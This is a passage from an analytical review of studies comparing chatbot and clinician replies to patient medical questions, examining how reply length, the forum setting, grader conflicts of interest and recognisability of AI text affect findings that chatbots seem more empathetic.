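The published results also conflict. In a conference abstract on the same ten questions, Soroudi and the team reported that brief replies did score significantly higher for empathy than the clinicians' replies (p < 0.001). However, the average and spread given for the brief replies, 2.875 and 0.75, are identical to those for all the ChatGPT replies, so one set of numbers may be a copying error. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the study is weak evidence that brevity removes the empathy gap.

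Howcroft and colleagues cite both this study and the 2023 study for the claim that restricting a chatbot to a clinician's typical length reduces its perceived empathy. The 2023 study doesn't support that claim, because Ayers and colleagues selected the physicians' longer replies and left the chatbot's replies unchanged.

The second study, *Assessing Empathy in Large Language Models with Real-World Physician-Patient Interactions* (Luo, Warren and colleagues, 2024), used 491 messages from prostate cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic who had undergone surgery to remove the prostate, along with their physicians' replies. The researchers set no word limit for ChatGPT at first, but limited it to 100 words after seeing how much it wrote. Its replies then averaged 104 words, compared with 78 for the physicians.

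Three patients who had undergone the same operation compared the two replies to each of 70 questions and chose the more empathetic one. The majority chose ChatGPT's reply for 51 of the questions (72.85%). Its replies were still a third longer on average, compared with four times as long in the 2023 study.

The result is weaker evidence about length than it first appears, because the researchers had told ChatGPT to respond with empathy and had given the physicians no such instruction. The three patients also agreed with one another less than chance would predict, with a Fleiss' kappa of −0.15 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Together with the majority result, this implies that they were unanimous on only about 10 to 15 questions and that ChatGPT won between 53% and 64% of the individual votes. That range is fairer to compare with the 78.6% in the 2023 study than the majority result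 is, although the graders in that study chose the better reply rather than the more empathetic one.

In one example from Luo and colleagues, patients judged a physician's short reply more empathetic than ChatGPT's longer one. In 27 words, the physician told a patient that trazodone, which he was taking for sleep, could be contributing to his priapism (a prolonged, often painful erection), and advised him to stop taking it and ask his primary care physician for an alternative. ChatGPT wrote about 60 words on sleep and hormone therapy, promised to "work together to find a solution" and did not mention the priapism. Experts' shorter answers have also beaten long chatbot answers in other comparisons.

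### Adjusting for word count in diabetes counselling

Another way to handle length is to leave the replies as they are and estimate how scores change with each additional word. Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, did this for questions about continuous glucose monitors, sensors that people with diabetes wear to track their blood sugar. The researchers built 12 cases by combining real sensor data with invented patient histories. Six senior diabetes clinicians in the United Kingdom each answered 12 questions on each of two cases, producing 144 replies. A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered the same questions and could look up clinical guidelines.

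The researchers suggested that the clinicians write 150 to 250 words, but the clinicians averaged 73. The chatbot had no word limit and averaged 211, the same as ChatGPT in the 2023 study. These clinicians knew they were in a study and had a suggested length, so writing for strangers on a forum can't be the only reason doctors are brief.

The same six clinicians then scored the replies from 1 to 5 on six aspects of quality. Three clinicians scored each reply, and none scored their own. The chatbot averaged 4.37 overall and the clinicians 3.58. Guo and colleagues estimated the chatbot's lead at 0.78 points overall and 1.06 for empathy.

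Word count was not significantly related to overall quality in either the clinicians' or the chatbot's replies. Each additional word was associated with a change of −0.00055 points for the clinicians and +0.00072 for the chatbot. At the upper ends of the uncertainty intervals, each word added 0.0005 points for the clinicians and 0.0021 for the chatbot. Over the difference in length of about 138 words, that amounts to between 0.07 and 0.29 points. Even at the higher figure, length would account for little more than a third of the chatbot's lead in overall quality.

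Longer clinician replies scored lower on empathy, by about 0.24 points for every additional 100 words, while the chatbot's replies showed no significant relationship between length and empathy. The clinicians' result more likely reflects who wrote the long replies than an effect of length itself. One clinician averaged 191 words and another fewer than 40, and the analysis did not account for which clinician wrote each reply. If the wordiest clinician had a dry style, longer replies would tend to score lower on empathy even if length had no effect.

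The chatbot's scores tended to be higher than those of each of the six clinicians, including that wordy clinician, whose average answer length was within about 20 words of the chatbot's. This is close to a length-matched comparison, but it involves only one writer answering 24 questions, so it cannot establish whether length explains the preference. It suggests that a chatbot can still score higher than a clinician who writes nearly as much.

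The adjustment has limits too. It assumes that every additional word has the same effect, which is doubtful when some replies have 30 words and others 250. Few clinicians' replies were as long as the chatbot's, so the estimate also depends on extending a trend beyond most of the data. Guo and colleagues concluded that length did not explain the overall gap but cautioned that the length and style of the chatbot's replies might have influenced the graders, especially on empathy.

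### What the extra words contain

Ruben and colleagues analysed the wording of the 2023 replies. Eleven research assistants, who did not know that a chatbot had written any of the replies, rated 13 features of them from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). The chatbot's replies scored higher than the physicians' for encouraging follow-up (2.71 against 1.61), giving biomedical information (2.07 against 1.51), acknowledging the patient's feelings (1.81 against 1.19) and, by a smaller margin, offering reassurance (1.75 against 1.46). At least some of the extra words therefore carried content that a patient might value.

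The replies differed most in how hurried the writer seemed, with the physicians' scoring 2.42 and the chatbot's 1.11. This is hard to separate from length, because a 17-word reply will probably look hurried however carefully the physician has thought about it. Ruben and colleagues did not adjust for word count, so their findings don't show whether a physician who fitted the same acknowledgement and advice into 60 words would have scored as well as the chatbot did with 200.

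*Empathy AI in healthcare* also leaves unclear whether length itself raised the ratings. Muthukumar (2025) asked 30 people to rate replies to nine scenarios, mostly about delivering bad news, easing frustration and giving care. ChatGPT and Claude each averaged 4.1 out of 5 for compassion, and health professionals averaged 2.6. Longer replies typically scored higher, but they may also have offered more help. Muthukumar noted that the high-scoring replies suggested actions and offered several kinds of support.

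Comparing replies of different lengths from the same writer at least removes differences between writers. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) prompted two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 500 characters to 1,900, and Qwen's from about 820 to 2,520. Both models' scores rose as their answers got longer.

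That benchmark scores answers against a list of criteria, so a longer answer has more chances to meet them. The researchers pointed out that asking for more detail changes both the content and the length of an answer, and that their results combine the two effects. The experiment therefore shows that asking for more detail can raise a score when graders are looking for particular content, but not that clinicians reward padding.

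Patients themselves seem to find physicians' replies too short. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, a study of questions about weight-loss surgery, patients rated length on a scale from 1 (far too short) to 5 (far too long), with 3 as the ideal. The physicians' replies averaged 2.4 and the chatbot's 3.4, so patients apparently wanted a length in between. They also rated the chatbot's replies as much more complete, 4.5 against 3.4.

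In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors who edited chatbot answers to patients' questions also typically shortened them, from an average of 356 characters to 264. Longer answers tended to be more complete in that study, but the researchers warned that such answers could overwhelm patients.

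## Whether forum volunteers were a fair comparison

The doctors in the 2023 study were unpaid and answering strangers on a social network. They had no continuing responsibility for the people they advised and could not see their medical records or earlier test results. Most readers knew the doctors only by a username and a label. Doctors might write quite differently to their own patients, so the answers the chatbot beat may be a poor sample of what physicians can do.

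The objection matters because Ayers and colleagues proposed using chatbots to draft replies in clinics, where the patient's own doctor, nurse or support staff would otherwise write them. Outperforming forum volunteers doesn't show that a chatbot writes better replies than a clinic's doctors, nurses and support staff.

### Style, effort and information

In *Machine-Made Empathy?*, a letter to *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi (2023) suggested that the forum may have influenced how much empathy the physicians expressed. The physicians were writing on Reddit in a style typical of a social network, while the chatbot used its "standard chat level" of empathy. Vannacci and colleagues argued that the results might have been more comparable if the researchers had told the chatbot to respond like a Reddit user.

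They also described empathy as something people learn. Physicians can learn to show it by listening actively, for example, or by acknowledging a patient's feelings and expressing concern. If so, the 2023 scores measure the empathy the volunteers showed in one setting, which may be well below what they can show in a consulting room.

In the Science Media Centre's collection of expert reactions, James Davenport, a professor of information technology at the University of Bath, said that the doctors in the six published exchanges made no attempt to be empathetic, knowing that their answers were public, whereas ChatGPT is aimed at one-to-one conversation. He called this "far from being a level comparison" on empathy. Maria Liakata said that readers know little about the physicians' background, experience or command of English, any of which could have lowered their scores.

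For Ayers and colleagues' purpose, a more informative comparison would leave the chatbot unchanged and replace the volunteers with clinicians who write to patients as part of their job. Telling the chatbot to imitate a Reddit user would bring the two styles closer and would probably narrow the gap in empathy, but a clinic has no use for a chatbot that writes that way.

Ayers, Dredze and Smith (2023), who co-wrote the study, replied to the letter in the journal's November issue. In the original article, Ayers and colleagues named the use of forum exchanges as their main limitation but did not discuss whether doctors write less carefully or less warmly on a social network than at work.

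Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, partly defended the comparison. He told the Science Media Centre that it was fair because ChatGPT and the doctors were both answering online questions "with no other information about the patient". A doctor with access to the patient's medical record would have had an advantage unrelated to skill at writing answers.

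Cristianini also thought that comparing only text favoured the machine, because text is the natural medium for a language model but not for a doctor. His father, a doctor, sometimes took phone calls in the middle of the night from people who were scared of dying and needed to hear him. Cristianini was unsure whether a chatbot could, or should, ever try to play that role.

The volunteers had one advantage over doctors at work: they could choose which questions to answer, while ChatGPT had to answer the ones they chose. Clinicians with full inboxes also don't necessarily write much more than volunteers. The Mayo Clinic physicians whom Luo and colleagues studied averaged 78 words per reply to patients, compared with 52 for the volunteers.

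Replacing the volunteers with working clinicians could therefore move the result in either direction, depending largely on how long the clinicians had for each answer and whether a good answer required knowing the patient.

### Drug questions to a hospital service

In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) compared ChatGPT with physicians who had time to answer and did so as part of their job. Hannover Medical School, a German university hospital, runs a drug information centre that health professionals can consult about medicines. Physicians and pharmacists draft an answer to each question, and a senior physician discusses and approves it before it goes out.

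The researchers took 70 consecutive questions that the centre received between June and October 2023. Physicians had sent 68 of them, and 68 concerned a particular patient. More than half were about drugs that might add to or counteract each other's effects. The researchers entered each question into a new ChatGPT session in the original German, with no further instructions.

Three doctors graded the answers without labels showing which was which. They had one, four and 23 years of experience, and the most experienced was a specialist in clinical pharmacology. They used the 2023 study's quality scale and its forced choice between the two responses. They did not score empathy, but they recorded whether each answer contained factual errors, which the 2023 graders had not assessed separately.

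The graders almost always preferred the physicians' answers. ChatGPT won 3 of the 210 votes, or 1.4%. It won 78.6% in the 2023 study, although both studies used GPT-3.5. All three graders gave the physicians' answers a median quality score of 5 and ChatGPT's a median of 2.

The gap in writing was much smaller: on a separate five-point scale for language, the three graders' medians were 5, 5 and 4 for the physicians and 4, 5 and 3 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's answers were more than twice as long, with a median of 186 words against 77, but their fluency and length weren't enough to make these graders prefer them.

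The three graders reported factual errors in 46%, 33% and 56% of ChatGPT's answers and in 6%, 7% and 17% of the physicians', listed from the least to the most experienced grader. They often disagreed about which answers were wrong, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but each found errors in at least three times as many of ChatGPT's answers as of the physicians'. They also counted some omissions as errors, which partly explains the physicians' rate.

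Two other members of the team picked out the most clinically important errors on each side. ChatGPT described tazobactam, a drug given with an antibiotic to protect it from bacterial enzymes, as a sedative. It called Actrapid, a brand of insulin, a painkiller. It also recommended monitoring direct oral anticoagulants, a newer class of blood thinner, with an unsuitable clotting test. The physicians' worst errors were omissions, such as not addressing the increased risk of bleeding when a patient takes aspirin with another blood thinner.

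The Hannover physicians were not forum volunteers, but the two studies also differed in several other ways. Krichevsky and colleagues suggested that ChatGPT may have done badly partly because the questions were in German, since about 93% of its training text was in English. Language is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They cite an earlier study in which Morath and colleagues translated drug questions from German into English before giving them to ChatGPT, and 38% of the answers were still false.

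The questions were also much harder than most of those on r/AskDocs. Doctors had written them for other doctors, with unexplained abbreviations and sometimes without a clearly stated question. Krichevsky and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT might answer laypeople adequately but still struggle to communicate at a professional level. That explanation could be right even if the forum volunteers' answers were not unusually poor.

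Time was another difference. The researchers estimated from experience, without measuring it, that the centre's experts typically needed 30 to 120 minutes per answer. No clinic could spend an hour on every message it receives. The Hannover answers, each approved by a senior physician, are therefore as unrepresentative of ordinary clinic replies as the volunteers' answers, but in the opposite direction.

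The grading also differed. The Hannover instructions gave a detailed definition of quality that included sound evidence, attention to the individual patient and the absence of irrelevant or redundant material. A short expert answer should do well by that standard. The graders, who were coauthors of the article, also recognised nearly all of ChatGPT's answers as AI-written, so their expectations may have influenced their scores.

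Professional advisers don't always outperform chatbots, either. Krichevsky and colleagues describe a study by Helgestad and colleagues at a similar advisory service in Denmark. Evaluators there rated GPT-3.5's answers as good as or better than the physicians' for 39 of 49 questions, and GPT-4's for 48 of 49. The evaluators knew which answers came from ChatGPT and were not independent of the study, which weakens the evidence. Still, the outcome was nearly the reverse of Hannover's, even though the service, the kind of question and one of the models were much the same.

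The Hannover study shows that GPT-3.5's success on r/AskDocs did not extend to every kind of medical question, but it cannot show how much of that success came from being compared with volunteers.

### Messages from cancer patients

Questions from patients to their own doctors are closer to the use that Ayers and colleagues proposed. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 4,257 records of written consultations from 17 oncologists across China. The records covered both new and existing patients of these oncologists.

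The researchers divided the records into two groups. In the 2,364 "patient education" records, the patient wanted an explanation of a symptom or test result. In the 1,893 "medical decision-making" records, the patient wanted help with a treatment decision. Records that involved both went into the second group.

The researchers gave GPT-4 the patient's messages in their original order and any details the patient had reported about age, symptoms, tests and treatment, but not the oncologist's replies. A panel of three oncologists then rated both sets of replies for accuracy, completeness and safety, and 20 people undergoing cancer treatment rated them for completeness, trustworthiness and empathy. Two of the patients rated each record.

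| | Education: physicians | Education: GPT-4 | Decisions: physicians | Decisions: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully accurate, according to oncologists | 95.1% | 92.4% | 98.0% | 96.9% |
| Fully complete, according to oncologists | 93.6% | 97.3% | 96.9% | 97.6% |
| At least moderately complete, according to patients | 84.3% | 94.8% | 88.1% | 64.7% |
| At least moderately trustworthy, according to patients | 77.5% | 77.6% | 93.3% | 50.7% |
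| Median empathy, according to patients (1 to 5) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The patients trusted GPT-4 and the physicians about equally on messages about education. On messages about decisions, they rated 93.3% of the physicians' replies at least moderately trustworthy, but only 50.7% of GPT-4's. Their median empathy score for GPT-4 was also two points lower on decisions than on education, while the physicians' median was the same for both. The panel of oncologists disagreed with the patients about empathy, rating GPT-4 higher than the physicians on both kinds of message.

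Bai and colleagues' counts do not support their further conclusion that GPT-4 was as accurate as the physicians on education and less accurate on decisions. The oncologists found errors in 180 of GPT-4's education replies and 117 of the physicians', a gap of 2.7 percentage points. For decisions the figures were 59 and 38, a gap of 1.1 points. The article gives p-values of 0.39 for education and less than 0.001 for decisions, but a chi-squared test on the published counts, the method the researchers said they used, gives about 0.0008 and 0.1. GPT-4 therefore made more errors than the physicians on both kinds of message, and the evidence that it was particularly weak on decisions comes from the patients.

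The researchers attributed that weakness to missing information. Patients who write to a doctor they know tend to leave out their history, because the doctor knows it. If such a patient complains of nausea and a poor appetite, the oncologist will consider whether the tumour or the chemotherapy is responsible. GPT-4 has only the message and may suggest a change of diet. In one case, a patient with a history of breast cancer wrote about persistent back pain, and GPT-4 put it down to the muscles and bones. The researchers noted that a physician would have considered whether the cancer had spread.

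The r/AskDocs setting fits the objection to the 2023 study well. Neither the doctors nor the chatbot knew anything about the patient beyond the post, so the doctors lacked the background knowledge they often have at work. Posters knew they were writing to strangers and had reason to explain themselves fully, which produced the kind of self-contained question that suits a chatbot.

The study also has weaknesses, which don't all favour the same side. Of the 60 oncologists invited, 17 agreed to take part and supplied their own records, so they may have been unusually confident in their replies. GPT-4 could not ask the patients anything, and it saw their answers to the oncologists' questions without the questions themselves, which would have given it extra information but made the messages harder to follow. On the other hand, the oncologists averaged only about five years of experience, and the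 less experienced among them made most of the physicians' errors, so more senior doctors might have widened the gap.

### Clinicians answering their own patients

Only two of the 15 studies in the review by Howcroft and colleagues compared a chatbot with clinicians who were replying to their own patients and had access to the patients' records.

In *Comparing the quality of ChatGPT- and physician-generated responses to patients' dermatology questions*, Reynolds and colleagues (2024) took 31 patient messages and the dermatologists' replies from an electronic medical record, then gave the same messages to GPT-3.5. Ten reviewers, seven of them physicians, compared the replies without knowing the source. They strongly preferred the dermatologists' replies and rated them significantly higher for readability and empathy. The standardized mean difference for empathy was −0.99, where a negative value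 favors the dermatologists. The three reviewers who weren't physicians also tended to prefer the dermatologists' replies, but their result was not statistically significant.

The other study had a different outcome. Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, asked 16 primary care physicians to judge replies to messages from internal medicine patients. Physicians, nurses and other staff had written some replies, and GPT-4 had written the rest. The judges rated GPT-4's replies higher for communication style and empathy (the standardized mean difference for empathy was 0.48) and about equal in quality. GPT-4's replies were also longer and harder to read, which could be a problem for patients who read less easily.

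Both figures are well below the 2023 study's 1.91 and the pooled average of 0.87. All 13 pooled studies appear below, grouped by where the questions came from. Positive numbers mean graders found the chatbot more empathetic.

| Questions | Who answered | Difference in empathy |
|---|---|---|
| **Public forums and websites** | | |
| General health, r/AskDocs (the 2023 study) | Volunteer physicians | 1.91 |
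| General health, Germany | Physicians | 1.44 |
| Blood test results | Physicians | 1.44 |
| Mental health | Licensed mental health professionals | 0.97 |
| Autism | Physicians | 0.80 |
| **Clinicians' own patients, with records** | | |
| Internal medicine | Physicians, nurses and other staff | 0.48 |
| Dermatology | Dermatologists | −0.99 |
| **Other settings** | | |
| Complaints to a hospital | Patient relations officers | 2.08 |
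| Thyroid conditions | Surgeons | 1.42 |
| Breast reconstruction | Surgeons and advanced practice providers | 0.83 |
| Outpatient reception | Nurses | 0.79 |
| Lupus | Rheumatologists | 0.23 |
| Multiple sclerosis | Neurologists | 0.15 |

The chatbot's lead tends to be larger in studies that took their questions from the public internet. The simple average is 1.31 for those five studies and 0.62 for the other eight. One would expect this difference if people who answer on forums show less empathy than clinicians do at work.

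The pattern is suggestive but not proof. Results from the eight studies outside the forums range from −0.99 to 2.08, and the largest lead of all was over hospital staff whose job was to answer complaints, so a large gap evidently doesn't require a forum. Howcroft and colleagues attribute 97% of the variation among the 13 results to real differences between the studies rather than chance, but the setting is only one possible explanation. The studies also differed in their chatbots, graders, scales and specialties, and some compared the chatbot with nurses or administrative staff instead of doctors.

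The argument that knowing the patient matters rests on only two studies, which had opposite results on whether the chatbot or the clinicians were more empathetic. Their results differ by 1.47, which is more than the difference between the 2023 study and the internal medicine study. The choice of model may partly explain this, since the dermatologists were compared with GPT-3.5 and the internal medicine staff with GPT-4. Across the whole review, GPT-4's average lead was 1.03 and GPT-3.5's was 0.51, although that difference could be due to chance.

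Dermatology itself is another possible explanation. Clinicians showed more empathy than the chatbot in only one other study in the review, and they were also dermatologists, in live chats with people who were not their own patients. The researchers compared them with Med-PaLM 2, a Google model built for medical questions, and counted empathetic phrases instead of asking for ratings. Skin complaints, or the way dermatologists write, might favour the clinicians whether or not they know the patient.

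The two studies of clinicians' own patients measured empathy differently. The dermatology reviewers rated every reply from 1 to 5. In the internal medicine study, the judges first decided whether a reply was usable and could then select empathy as a reason. Howcroft and colleagues had to convert both measures to a common scale, so the figure of 0.48 is less comparable with the others than it looks.

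The review also covers only empathy, so it cannot show whether clinicians who know their patients give better medical answers, which is where having the patient's record ought to help most. The scoping review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* notes that chatbot replies rated more empathetic sometimes agreed less with the scientific consensus and had more potential for harm.

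Other reviews suggest that the forum alone doesn't explain the chatbot's lead. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a second meta-analysis, found an average empathy difference of about 1.0 in the chatbots' favour across primary care, specialist consultations and mental health support. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI replies to patient messages from 2023 to 2025, and reports that graders often rated the AI's replies as comparable to clinicians' and sometimes better. Most of those studies used simulated or de-identified messages, so they too may have left out some of what a patient's own doctor would know.

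### Specialists against a newer model

These comparisons used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI has since released several stronger generations of models, so the older models' worst mistakes are a poor guide to what current ones would do.

The diabetes study by Guo and colleagues compared a much newer model, GPT-5.1, with six senior clinicians rather than anonymous volunteers writing quick replies on a social network. The chatbot still scored higher on both quality and empathy.

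But the patients in that study had invented histories, which the researchers had written out in full. The clinicians had no earlier conversations with them to draw on and no follow-up visits, so the study, like r/AskDocs, left out what a doctor learns from looking after someone.

Better models probably help more with some of the failures in Hannover and China than with others. A model that was more accurate about medicines would not confuse insulin with a painkiller, but it would still fail to account for chemotherapy that a patient had not mentioned, unless it prompted the patient for that information or the clinic gave it access to the record.

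## Who the graders were, and whether they could tell

The five clinicians who scored the replies in the 2023 study were also coauthors of the article. Ayers and colleagues acknowledged that this could have biased the scores, even though the graders were not told which reply came from the chatbot and had not seen any early results. Blinding protects against this bias only if graders can't work out the source. A grader who recognises the chatbot's style also knows that the finding would be more striking if the chatbot did better, and may unintentionally judge its replies more generously.

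### The graders and their interests

Four of the five graders were physicians: Dennis Faix, Aaron Goodman, Michael Hogarth and Davey Smith. The fifth, Jessica Kelley, has a master's degree in nursing. According to the list of contributions in Ayers and colleagues' article, Faix and Smith also helped design the study, Faix worked on the statistical analysis and Smith obtained funding, so at least two of the graders knew what they were comparing and why.

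Hogarth's disclosure is the most relevant to the scores because he advised LifeLink, a company that makes healthcare chatbots. Goodman reported fees from one drug company, and Smith reported fees or stock options from ten companies, mostly in drugs and diagnostics. Kelley and Faix disclosed nothing.

Several authors who did not grade had interests in data or technology companies. Ayers owned shares in Health Watcher and in Good Analytics, a data analytics company he had run until June 2018. Mark Dredze also owned part of Good Analytics, and Eric Leas received fees from it during the study. Christopher Longhurst advised Doximity, an online network for physicians, and held equity in it. No author disclosed a financial tie to OpenAI. The Burroughs Wellcome Fund, the National Institutes of Health and an institute at the university funded the study but had no role in its design or conduct.

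EBSCO's *Physicians vs. AI Chatbots*, a critique from the editors of the clinical reference DynaMed, called these conflicts of interest significant. ChatGPT had written most of the critique and left out the conflicts, so the editors added them in a postscript. But only one grader had disclosed an interest in chatbots, and that grader could not have produced the result alone. Bias from professional interest is harder to rule out, because all five graders stood to gain from an article that attracted attention.

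### Whether style gave the chatbot away

The researchers removed explicit clues to who had written each reply but did not change the style. In one published exchange, a person who had swallowed a toothpick asked about the risk of dying. The physician replied that many people swallow "razorblades and toothpicks without issue" and advised going to an emergency room if a stomach ache developed. The chatbot wrote that it was natural to be concerned, explained that wood is not toxic and said twice that serious harm was highly unlikely. All three graders preferred the chatbot's reply, which scored 4.33 for empathy against the physician's 2.00.

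The DynaMed editors thought the chatbot's replies were "pretty clearly from a chatbot" and used this exchange as their example. They argued that no real clinician would respond with empathy to a hypothetical question about a toothpick. The example is weaker than they suggest, because the chatbot and the physician both answered as if the person had really swallowed the toothpick. But the published replies support their broader point, as the words "important to" appear in all six from the chatbot and in none of the six from physicians.

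Length was another clue, because the longer reply in a pair was usually the chatbot's. Each pair contained exactly one chatbot reply, so a grader who recognised either reply knew the source of both. Graders read an average of 117 pairs each, enough to become familiar with the chatbot's style.

Recognizing the chatbot's answers could have biased graders in either direction. A grader who expected the chatbot to be thorough might have scored it generously when unsure, while one who distrusted it might have looked harder for mistakes. In Krichevsky and colleagues' Hannover study of drug questions, graders identified 99% to 100% of ChatGPT's replies and voted against nearly all of them.

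Ayers and colleagues did not report the simple check of asking the graders, after they had scored each pair, which reply they thought the chatbot had written. Other researchers have run this check, with very different results.

### How often readers can tell

*Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test* (Nov, Singh and Mann, 2023) tested whether laypeople could tell a chatbot's answers from a clinician's. The test took place in January 2023, a month after the public-forum study collected its chatbot replies. The researchers took ten patient questions from electronic health records, with one clinician's answers, and asked ChatGPT to answer each question in about the same number of words as the clinician. The 392 participants saw one answer to each question. They were told that a chatbot had written five of the ten answers, and were paid a bonus of up to $3 for correct guesses.

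Participants correctly identified 65.5% of the chatbot's answers and 65.1% of the clinician's, where guessing would have given 50%. They would get about the same score by recognising 30% of the answers and guessing the rest. The share of participants who were right ranged from 49% to 85.7%, depending on the question.

The 2023 graders probably had an easier task. Nov and colleagues matched the lengths of the answers, removed the chatbot's recommendations to consult a healthcare provider and corrected the clinician's typing errors. Ayers and colleagues reported none of these changes, and the chatbot's published replies often advise seeing a provider. Comparing two replies side by side is also easier than judging one alone. A person who is right 65% of the time with single answers would be right about 71% of the time with pairs, by the standard formula from signal detection theory.

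Clinicians have not always done better than laypeople. Bernstein, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Ophthalmologist and Large Language Model Chatbot Responses*, gave eight ophthalmologists answers to 200 eye-care questions from an online forum. They distinguished chatbot from human answers with 61% accuracy. Part of their difficulty was that they suspected AI almost everywhere. According to the review *Opportunities and Challenges of Chatbots in Ophthalmology*, they attributed 79% of the chatbot's answers to AI, but also 64.6% of the human ones. (Those percentages imply an accuracy of 57%, so the published figures don't quite agree.)

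*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a similar test by Kaur and colleagues, in which 49 health professionals identified 73% of GPT-3.5's messages but only 50% of the doctors' messages. Physicians did somewhat better in *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, a 2025 study of radiation oncology questions, identifying 72% of the model's answers and 78% of the clinicians'. The physicians were less likely to recognise a clinician's answer as human the longer it was, which suggests they used length as a clue.

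Readers with no particular reason to expect AI-generated text may rarely recognize it. *Rethinking Pediatric Asthma Education Through Large Language Model Generation and Simplification* studied written health information rather than replies to patients. Only 7.3% of the 344 people who read AI-generated text identified it as such, and the rest attributed it to people. Medical professionals were no better than patients' families at identifying the source. The 2023 graders could not have assumed that people wrote all the replies if they knew that one in every pair came from a chatbot.

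The share of chatbot answers that readers recognize therefore ranges from almost none to almost all, depending on the readers, the texts and what the readers expect. In the 2023 study, the style of the answers was unedited, their lengths differed greatly, and the graders saw many pairs to learn from. The graders could therefore probably identify the chatbot well above chance, though nobody can now say how often they did.

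### Whether the graders agreed with one another

If the graders had very different tastes, the average of their scores would be a poor guide to what any one of them thought. A reply that three graders rate 3, 3 and 3 has the same average as one they rate 1, 3 and 5. Researchers therefore often report a measure of agreement that allows for the fact that graders sometimes agree by chance. One of these measures is Krippendorff's alpha:

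alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Like Fleiss' kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Krichevsky and colleagues treated 0.8 or more as reliable and anything below 0.667 as insufficient. Alpha for their three graders was 0.943 on which response was better and 0.789 on the quality of information, but −0.160 on the quality of language.

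Alpha can be misleading when nearly all the votes go one way. The Hannover physicians won 207 of 210 votes. If the three dissenting votes were on different questions, about 2.9% of the pairs of graders on the same question disagreed. Recording each vote as "response A" or "response B" gives the published alpha of 0.943. The order was random, so chance would produce disagreement about half the time, and 1 − 0.029/0.5 is about 0.94. Recording the same votes as "physician" or "chatbot" gives an alpha of about zero, because so few votes went to the chatbot that chance would also produce only about 3% disagreement.

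Ayers and colleagues reported no statistic for agreement between graders in the main text of their 2023 study. They argued that any disagreement would be reflected in the variance of the scores and partly in the width of the confidence intervals. But the intervals also widen when the replies differ in quality, so they don't show how much the graders disagreed.

The vote totals also don't show whether the graders agreed more often than chance would predict. If each grader had voted for the chatbot 78.6% of the time, regardless of the question and the other graders' votes, all three would still have agreed on about half the questions (0.786³ + 0.214³ ≈ 0.50). The three graders were unanimous on four of the six published exchanges, but six exchanges are too few to distinguish real agreement from chance.

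Disagreement among the graders would make the score of any single reply less reliable, but it would not explain the chatbot's lead, because random differences in taste push a vote towards an even split. Five coauthors with the same hopes for the study could agree closely and still be biased, so a better test is to have people who had no part in the study grade the same replies.

### The same replies, judged by outsiders

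Ruben and colleagues did this with 65 of the original 195 exchanges, chosen at random after excluding replies that asked for more information. The sample resembled the full set in length and in the original scores for quality and empathy. The researchers recruited 2,484 people online in the United States, who had no stake in the result, and kept the 1,454 who passed an attention check, summarised the patient's question accurately and remembered who had supposedly written the reply.

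The experiment had a 2×2 design, which means that it varied two things independently: who had really written the reply and whether a label attributed it to a physician or a chatbot. These are the average empathy scores, from 1 to 5:

| | Labelled as a physician's | Labelled as a chatbot's |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot wrote it | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician wrote it | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The chatbot's replies scored about one point higher than the physicians' under either label. Attributing a reply to a physician had a smaller effect, raising the score by 0.35 points if the chatbot had written it and by 0.25 if a physician had. The chatbot's replies still scored higher when both sets of replies were labeled correctly.

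Ruben and colleagues also compared the replies without regard to the label. In that analysis, the chatbot averaged 3.25 and the physicians 2.60. These averages are hard to reconcile with the table, which implies an overall average between 3.30 and 3.65 for the chatbot and between 2.33 and 2.58 for the physicians. The two analyses used slightly different numbers of questions, but that does not seem enough to explain the mismatch. The chatbot scored higher in both, by 0.65 points when the label was ignored and by about 1.0 in the table.

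The reported effect size for the 0.65-point gap, a Cohen's d of 0.56, is the average gap divided by the spread of the differences between paired replies. It isn't directly comparable with the standardized mean differences elsewhere in this literature, which use the spread of the scores themselves. Calculated that way, the effect size is about 0.83, still less than half the 1.91 for empathy in the 2023 study.

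The exclusions may have affected the results for the labels. Of the participants who remained, 978 had seen a physician label and 476 a chatbot label, an imbalance that Ruben and colleagues did not explain. If they originally assigned equal numbers to each label, far more people failed the checks after seeing the chatbot label, and those who remained may have differed from those excluded in attention or in attitude to AI. The comparison by who actually wrote the reply is safer because the groups were nearly equal, with 721 participants reading a chatbot's reply and 733 a physician's.

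In this experiment, people with nothing to gain also found the chatbot's replies more empathetic, so the coauthors' interest in the study, the main worry about using them as graders, cannot fully explain the chatbot's lead. That interest may still have enlarged the lead, but the coauthors' clinical training and the side-by-side comparison could have done so too.

The label results also suggest how recognizing the source might have affected the scores. If the 2023 graders had identified the source of every reply and reacted to it as these participants did, the relevant scores would be 3.30 for the chatbot's replies and 2.58 for the physicians', a gap of 0.72. If they had believed that physicians wrote every reply, the gap would have been 1.07, so recognition would have reduced the chatbot's lead by about a third.

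Ordinary distrust of AI therefore can't explain the 2023 result, since it would have worked against the chatbot. Enthusiasm for AI could have helped the chatbot. Some of the 2023 graders may have hoped or expected that it would win, and Ruben and colleagues did not test people with that attitude.

### The features that readers noticed

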